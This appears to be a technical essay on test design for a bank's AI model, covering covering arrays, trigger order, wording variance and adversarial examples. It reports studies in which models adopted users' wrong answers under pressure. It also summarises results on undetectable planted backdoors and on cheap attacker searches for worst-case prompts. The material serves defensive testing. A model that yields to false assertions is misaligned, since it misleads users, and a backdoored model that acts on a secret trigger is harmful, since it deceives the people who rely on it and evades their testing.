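Colbourn maintained the standard tables of the smallest known covering array sizes until 2025. Grömping (2026) reports in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* that archived copies remain online, but they contain only sizes and brief notes on sources, so a tester still has to construct the array. NIST offers almost 22,000 ready-made arrays, though Grömping notes in conference slides that some are substantially larger than the smallest known.

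### When a covered failure may not appear

If a trigger causes a failure with probability p and the tests contain it r times, the probability of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

When a triple triggers a failure only 1% of the time (p = 1%), it must appear in 299 runs to give the bank a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, as calculated earlier. Each pass through the 24-test array includes a given triple three times, so the bank needs 100 passes, or 2,400 runs. The 95% chance applies to each trigger separately, so if the assistant has 20 failures of this kind, the bank should expect to miss one on average.

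Random configurations do almost as well. Each one contains a given triple with probability 1/8, so a run exposes the failure with probability p/8. At p = 1%, a 95% chance takes 2,396 runs. The next table compares the two approaches for a failure that needs three factors:

| Failure rate with the trigger | Runs | Chance of missing it with the array | Chance of missing it with random configurations |
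|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 48 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 120 | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 240 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The array's only advantage is removing chance variation in how often the trigger appears. If the trigger always causes a failure, there is no other source of chance. If it causes a failure only 1% of the time, nearly all the uncertainty comes from randomness in the assistant's outputs, which the array cannot reduce.

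When a trigger always causes a failure, the array's advantage over random tests is larger if the bank wants to include every possible trigger. On average, 24 random tests leave out 71 of the 1,760 triples. To be 95% sure of including them all, the bank needs about 79 random tests, compared with 15 in the smallest array. For combinations of four levels, it needs about 186 random tests, compared with 24 in the smallest array.

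At low failure rates, repeating a small array can be worse than random testing. Half of the combinations of four levels appear only once in the 24-test array. If a four-level combination causes failures 1% of the time, 100 passes through the array miss it 25% of the time on average, while the same number of random tests (2,400) miss it 22% of the time.

With balanced two-level factors, a combination of m levels appears on average in one of every 2ᵐ runs, whatever the array's strength. A higher strength only spreads these appearances more evenly over the possible combinations. The bank should therefore repeat a small array only if new configurations are hard to set up.

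### A procedure for a fixed budget

To choose a design, the bank can estimate what share of failures each one would miss:

1. Estimate the share of failures at each trigger order from tests of similar assistants. Earlier tests probably found simple failures more easily, so divide the count at each order by the chance that those tests would have found such a failure.
2. Multiply each share by the average severity of failures at that order, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.
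3. For each design within the budget, calculate the chance of missing a trigger at each order.
4. Multiply these chances by the weights from step 2 and add them up. Repeat the calculation with pessimistic estimates, then choose the design with the smallest loss.

The table shows two assumed distributions. The first is close to the average of NIST's four software data sets, and the second has a heavier tail. The last three columns give the chance of missing a failure in about 2,400 runs, if the trigger causes a failure 1% of the time and the assistant never fails without it.

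| Trigger order | Software-like share | Heavier-tail share | Missed by 7 tests × 343 | Missed by 24 tests × 100 | Missed by 2,400 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% | 60% | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 79% | 55% | 47% |
| 6 | 1% | 6% | 89% | 76% | 69% |

If all failures are equally severe, the expected missed shares are:

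| Failure rate with the trigger | Design | Software-like | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7-test array, once | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| 100% | 24-test array, once | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 24 random tests | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 7-test array, 343 times | 7.2% | 25.3% |
| 1% | 24-test array, 100 times | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 2,400 random tests | 2.5% | 12.0% |

For failures that are certain to occur, the 24-test array is clearly the best of these designs. For failures that occur 1% of the time, random configurations are slightly better. Repeating the seven-test array is a poor use of the budget under either distribution. If the bank has to build each configuration by hand, for example by filling a simulated mailbox, it loses little by using the 24-test array, but it should still use a new customer request in each run where it can.

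Covering more factors together cannot make up for running too few tests. With the heavier tail and a 1% failure rate, 9,600 random tests would reduce the missed share from 12.0% to 1.8%. The failure rate is just as important. If triggers caused failures 5% of the time instead of 1%, 2,400 random tests would miss about 1.1%.

Even with the software-like distribution, random tests can miss a larger share of the harm than of the failures. If failures of order four or higher are five times as harmful as the others, 2,400 random tests miss 2.5% of failures but 8.1% of the harm.

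The shares are uncertain. If the bank has a representative record of 100 failures and none has an order above four, the true share above four could still be about 3%. If the failures above order four all had order six, 2,400 random tests would miss about two thirds of them, adding about 2 percentage points to the missed share. A record from pairwise tests is even weaker evidence that high-order failures are rare, and step 1 cannot correct a count of zero.

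A limited budget may also be a reason to stop before an array is complete. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEQTG*, generated pairwise tests for 100 random systems with two widely used tools. Covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. If failures are random, the bank may gain more by using those runs on its most severe combinations.

### Mixed strength and forbidden combinations

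The bank doesn't have to use the same strength for every factor. It might expect output format, time pressure, retrieved documents, tool access and the user's stated profession to interact in complicated ways, but not spelling. A mixed-strength array, also called a variable-strength array, covers larger combinations of some factors than of others. A 32-test fractional design of resolution IV can include all 32 combinations of those five factors and every combination of any three of the twelve factors. The smallest known array that covers every combination of any five of the twelve has 64 tests. The smaller design depends on the bank's choice of factors, since it could miss a four-factor failure that involves spelling.

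Some combinations are impossible. If the assistant can retrieve documents only when its tools are on, tests 3 and 7 of the seven-test array are invalid, because they have documents present and tools off. The bank could switch tools on in both, but test 3 is the only one that combines tools off with an urgent request. Fixing an array by hand can easily remove valid combinations that the bank meant to test.

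The bank should instead give the forbidden combinations to the program that generates the array. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest pairwise array for two-level factors is easy without constraints but NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case. Constraints can also imply other constraints. If documents require tools and tools require a logged-in user, then documents require a logged-in user.

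Yang and colleagues' program handles both forbidden combinations and combinations that the tests must include. It starts with a quickly built, imperfect set of tests, uses exact optimization to choose more tests for the pairs not yet covered, and then removes any redundant tests. The bank could require the few large combinations it considers most dangerous and cover everything else at a lower strength.

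### Finding the responsible combination

Suppose only test 1 of the seven-test array fails, and the bank knows that a single pair of levels is responsible. The bank still can't tell which pair it is, because 30 pairs appear in that test and no other. In a locating array, each possible trigger appears in a different set of tests, so the bank could identify the trigger from which tests fail.

Identifying one pair among 264 takes at least nine tests, because eight tests have only 256 possible patterns of passes and failures. Any array of strength three can identify the pair. For any two different pairs, such an array has a test that contains the first but not the second, so the two cannot produce the same pattern of failures. For the bank, 15 tests are enough if exactly one pair causes failures and does so every time.

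If failures are random, the bank has to repeat the tests until it can tell which have a raised failure rate. It could also start from a failing configuration and change one factor at a time. If the failure rate is 20% and a change does not affect it, 14 runs have a 96% chance of producing another failure. Checking all twelve factors would take 168 runs. At a failure rate of 1%, the same approach takes about 299 runs per factor, almost 3,600 in total. The bank would learn only which levels matter in that configuration, and a different combination could cause the same failure.

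### Reduced test sets on AI systems

Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for conventional open-source programs and found that a set's coverage, the share of value combinations it includes, is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

The results for AI systems are less favorable. M³-Test, the experiment with altered images and questions, makes a direct comparison possible because Wan and Wang ran all 400 combined tests. They could therefore calculate what a tester would have missed with a smaller selection. They considered questions that passed every single-change test but failed at least one combined test, and measured how many of these each selection of 25 combined tests would expose:

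| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| By how often each test failed on other models | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays treated the kind and strength of each alteration as four separate factors. They covered every pair of levels but still missed 43–47% of the vulnerable questions on average. With the factors divided this way, the missed failures must have a trigger order of three or four, because the arrays would have exposed any smaller trigger. The arrays' lead over random testing may be somewhat overstated, because when two tests produced identical inputs, the procedure replaced the duplicate with one of the strongest remaining alterations.

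Choosing the strongest alterations worked better than the best of the 64 arrays, but it still missed many failures. Among questions that passed all 25 tests with both alterations at maximum strength, 14% failed another combined test for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. Using all 100 tests with equal image and text strengths reduced these figures to about 8% and 7%. Many of the remaining failures occurred just below maximum strength. A stronger alteration did not include the weaker one's changes, since a typo could fall in a different place at each level.

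Records from other models were most useful when few tests could be run. Ten tests per question, chosen using these records, exposed about 70% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for the strongest alterations. The records used for each Qwen model included those of the other Qwen model, so records from unrelated models might help less. For the older model BLIP-2, the gain over the strongest alterations was only 5 points and could be due to chance. Collecting the records from scratch would take hundreds of thousands of model calls. A bank that has already tested its previous assistant thoroughly could use those results to decide which combinations to try first on a new one.

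In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) predict the results of larger combinations instead of running them. They measure how often a model stays correct with one or two alterations, then train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the tested model's accuracy with three or four. With three alterations at five strengths each, for example, they would test the 90 configurations with one or two alterations and predict the results for the 125 with all three. Across five image and language tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7%, and the method used 60–80% fewer model runs.

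The random forest is unnecessary if success rates multiply, as in the product rule described earlier for instructions. Arif and colleagues propose checking this rule on pairs before extending it to larger combinations. When accuracy is 99%, failures are rare, so the check needs more than 891 inputs per configuration.

Even a perfect match for every pair does not rule out a failure that needs three alterations, since no test with only two would contain the trigger. An error of several percentage points in average accuracy is also too large for the bank, because it could hide a combination that discloses account details in 5% of conversations.

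## Failures that small sets of factors cannot describe

All these test plans assume that a small combination of factor levels can describe a failure. But small changes in format and wording can also change a model's answer, so a failure might depend on a particular mix of commas, synonyms and typos that aren't on the bank's list of factors. If the bank added them all, the trigger order could be far higher than six.

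### Twenty weak cues

Suppose a request contains 20 small choices of wording, or cues, and each has two versions. One version raises the log-odds of disclosing account details by 0.5, and the other lowers them by 0.5, from a starting point of −6. If m cues are in the version that raises the log-odds, the total is

−6 + 0.5m − 0.5(20 − m) = m − 16.

The cues do not interact on this scale, and the paraphrases and typos that Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested behaved in a similar way.

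| Cues that raise the log-odds | Failure rate | Random configurations with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 59% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 14 | 12% | 5.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 88% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.0001% |

If the bank's threshold is a failure rate of 50%, the trigger order is 16. Fixing 15 cues is not enough, because the other five could bring the rate down to 27%. Any 16 of the 20 cues form a trigger, so there are 4,845 triggers.

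A covering array of strength six does not guarantee a test with 16 aligned cues. The 184,756 configurations in which exactly ten cues raise the log-odds form a covering array of strength ten, because whatever settings a tester picks for any ten cues, the other ten can bring the total to ten. Yet each of these configurations has a failure rate of only 0.25%. A real array would be much smaller and might include a test with 16 aligned cues by chance. A bank of random configurations would need about 505 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one such test.

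This failure has a short description, "at least 16 of these 20 cues", but that is a count rather than a small combination. A factorial experiment can find the failure if the cues are on the bank's list. Each cue raises the failure rate from 1.2% to 2.6%, averaged over the other cues. With about 7,500 random runs, the bank could estimate each cue's effect on the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.1, which is accurate enough to tell which version of each cue is harmful. It could then combine all 20 harmful versions and measure the 98% failure rate directly.

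### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

The same arithmetic appears in an early explanation of why image classifiers are easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behavior is enough to make classifiers vulnerable to such inputs, whereas researchers had suspected that the cause was too much nonlinearity.

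A linear classifier multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the most effective attack changes every number by ε in the direction that its weight favors. The score then moves by

ε × n × the average absolute weight.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, as the cues in a random prompt do, so their typical effect grows only in proportion to √n. If an image has 150,000 numbers and their weights are equal in size, the aligned changes have almost 400 times the typical effect of random ones.

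Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on adversarial ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random changes of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

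Later work found that linearity is not the whole explanation. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where these pieces begin and end along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the linear explanation assumes that both images lie on the same piece. The slope at the original image was also a poor guide to the slopes further along.

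Another explanation for adversarial examples is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that only some adversarial examples exploit these patterns.

Another explanation for adversarial examples is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks with controlled amounts of overlap. The most effective attacks they predicted from the overlap closely matched those found by search. They conclude that overlap is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), this interference is small on ordinary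 inputs but can be significant in the worst case.

None of these explanations limits how many parts of an input a failure can depend on. The linear one is the easiest for testers, because they can measure additive effects one cue at a time. If weak cues also interact, the worst combination may be much harder to find.

### Each level stands for many texts

The twenty-cue example assumes that the bank has listed every cue, but most wording choices are made within a level and are not listed. A test with one urgent sentence measures only the effect of that sentence. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake of generalizing from such a test the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark used. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them, and finds a significant difference between the two.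 A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Each result may be correct for the words used, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which treats the levels as fixed and the wordings as a random sample from a larger population. For request i, level c and wording j,

log-odds of failure = βc + wj + ui,

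where βc is the average for the level, wj is the wording's departure from that average, and ui is the effect of the request. The wording effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ, which the analyst estimates from the data. With V wordings per level, the estimated difference between two levels has a standard error of at least

τ × √(2/V),

however many requests the bank tests. In simulations by Messing, confidence intervals that ignored such variation contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed around the result for one particular setup. Messing's own model also includes interactions between wordings and items, since a phrase may matter only for certain requests.

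Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured the variation within levels directly. They asked five models questions about images and added a message in which the user asserted a wrong answer. There were five kinds of message, each with four wordings. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

| Kind of message | Least effective wording | Most effective wording | Average of four |
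|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 47.3% | 68.3% | 60.4% |
| Claim of expertise | 36.4% | 52.1% | 46.1% |
| Appeal to what others think | 25.5% | 43.1% | 34.2% |
| Strong conviction | 26.1% | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Stated belief | 24.6% | 32.5% | 27.8% |

The least effective plain statement began "It's" and the most effective began "The correct answer is". They differ by 21 points, more than the 14-point gap between the averages for plain statements and claims of expertise.

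The standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.94 between kinds of message and 0.45 between wordings of the same kind. Islam and colleagues conclude that the kind of message matters more than the wording. That is true across all five kinds, but one wording of each is not enough to rank similar kinds. In their main experiment, which used one wording per kind, stated beliefs had a significantly larger effect than strong conviction. With four wordings and fewer questions, the averages were in the opposite order and the difference was not significant.

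With τ = 0.45, the formula gives a standard error from wording alone of 0.64 for one wording per level and 0.32 for four. If two levels truly differ by 0.5, a tester who uses one wording of each will rank them in the wrong order about 22% of the time, even with unlimited runs, compared with about 6% for four wordings of each.

The bank should test each request in several wordings. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, gives each item only one pair of wordings. According to its design documentation, an apparent difference between two wordings could equally be a difference between the items.

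It may not be possible to break wording down into ordinary factors. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five models with several equivalent versions of grading instructions. Verdicts from identical prompts agreed at 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the prompts were reworded, agreement averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task. The researchers identified six ways in which the wordings differed, such as whether they assigned the model a role, but none consistently made different models agree more. Similarity in meaning did not predict agreement either, though the wordings were all so similar that this test had little chance of finding a relationship.

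A random effect can describe how much wordings vary without explaining why. Suppose urgency raises the log-odds of failure by 0.5 on average from a baseline failure rate of 1%, and the effects of individual wordings are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation, τ, of 1. An average urgent sentence then produces a failure rate of 1.6%, and 31% of urgent sentences are safer than the baseline. The worst of 1,000 urgent sentences would typically produce a rate of about 30%, and "urgent" would be a poor description of that failure. The 30% is an extrapolation, because a sample of 20 wordings is too small to estimate the worst of 1,000 reliably.

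### Planted triggers have no maximum order

A model could in principle fail for exactly one setting of all its factors, however many there are, so trigger order has no upper limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test of its answers can find an input on which it differs from the original.

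So no small combination of features can activate such a backdoor on its own. If six two-level features were enough, one in 64 random inputs would contain them, and a tester comparing the two versions would soon find a difference. A trigger that needs 40 such features appears in only about one in a trillion random inputs.

Testing for robustness has the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can have an adversarial example near every input even though no efficient method can distinguish it from a classifier that has none. The proofs rule out a general argument that passing enough tests makes a model safe against every input. However, they concern classifiers rather than chat assistants, and they do not show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

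### Ordinary use and deliberate search

Most of the bank's customers are not searching for the worst possible wording, so trigger order can still describe the failures that occur under a specified mix of requests, conditions and wordings.

In the twenty-cue example, if each cue is equally likely to take either version, the average failure rate is 1.9%. About 83% of failures occur with 15 or fewer aligned cues, and about one failure in 20,000 occurs with all 20. The bank could estimate the average rate accurately without seeing the worst configuration. Planted backdoors barely affect average failure rates either, because the inputs that activate them must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

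An attacker who can read the model's output probabilities needs only 21 prompts to find the worst configuration, one as a baseline and one to test each cue, while random sampling would take about a million on average. Attacks also do not have to look unnatural. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial examples also exist among realistic images.

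Heavy ordinary use can also reach rare configurations. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of many requests has a failure rate above some threshold. In the twenty-cue example, a million requests have a 61% chance of including the configuration with all 20 cues aligned. Jones and colleagues separately measure the probability that at least one request actually produces a failure, because many small risks can add up even if no single request is very risky. At an average failure rate of 1.9%, that probability reaches 95% after 156 requests.

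These calculations assume that the cues vary independently, but in real traffic they may not. Suppose 1% of requests come from an app whose template uses the harmful version of each cue 80% of the time. About half of those requests would fail, and the share of all requests with at least 16 aligned cues would roughly double. The bank should sample wordings from real traffic where it can, and measure again when that traffic changes.

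Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest randomly paraphrasing inputs as a defense, which could replace an attacker's chosen wording with more ordinary wording. Paraphrasing would not remove cues that are part of the content, such as the animals in a list. For backdoored classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a similar defense that adds random noise to each input. It works only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

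The bank can therefore still make claims about average failure rates if it states the distribution it tested and allows for variation in wording. Factor screening, which identifies the factors with the largest average effects, is also still useful.

It cannot claim that no prompt will make the assistant fail, or that every failure must come from some combination of six levels. Attackers have a reason to search for prompts that make the assistant disclose account details, so it is safer to have ordinary software check the customer's identity and to withhold the details from the assistant until the check succeeds.
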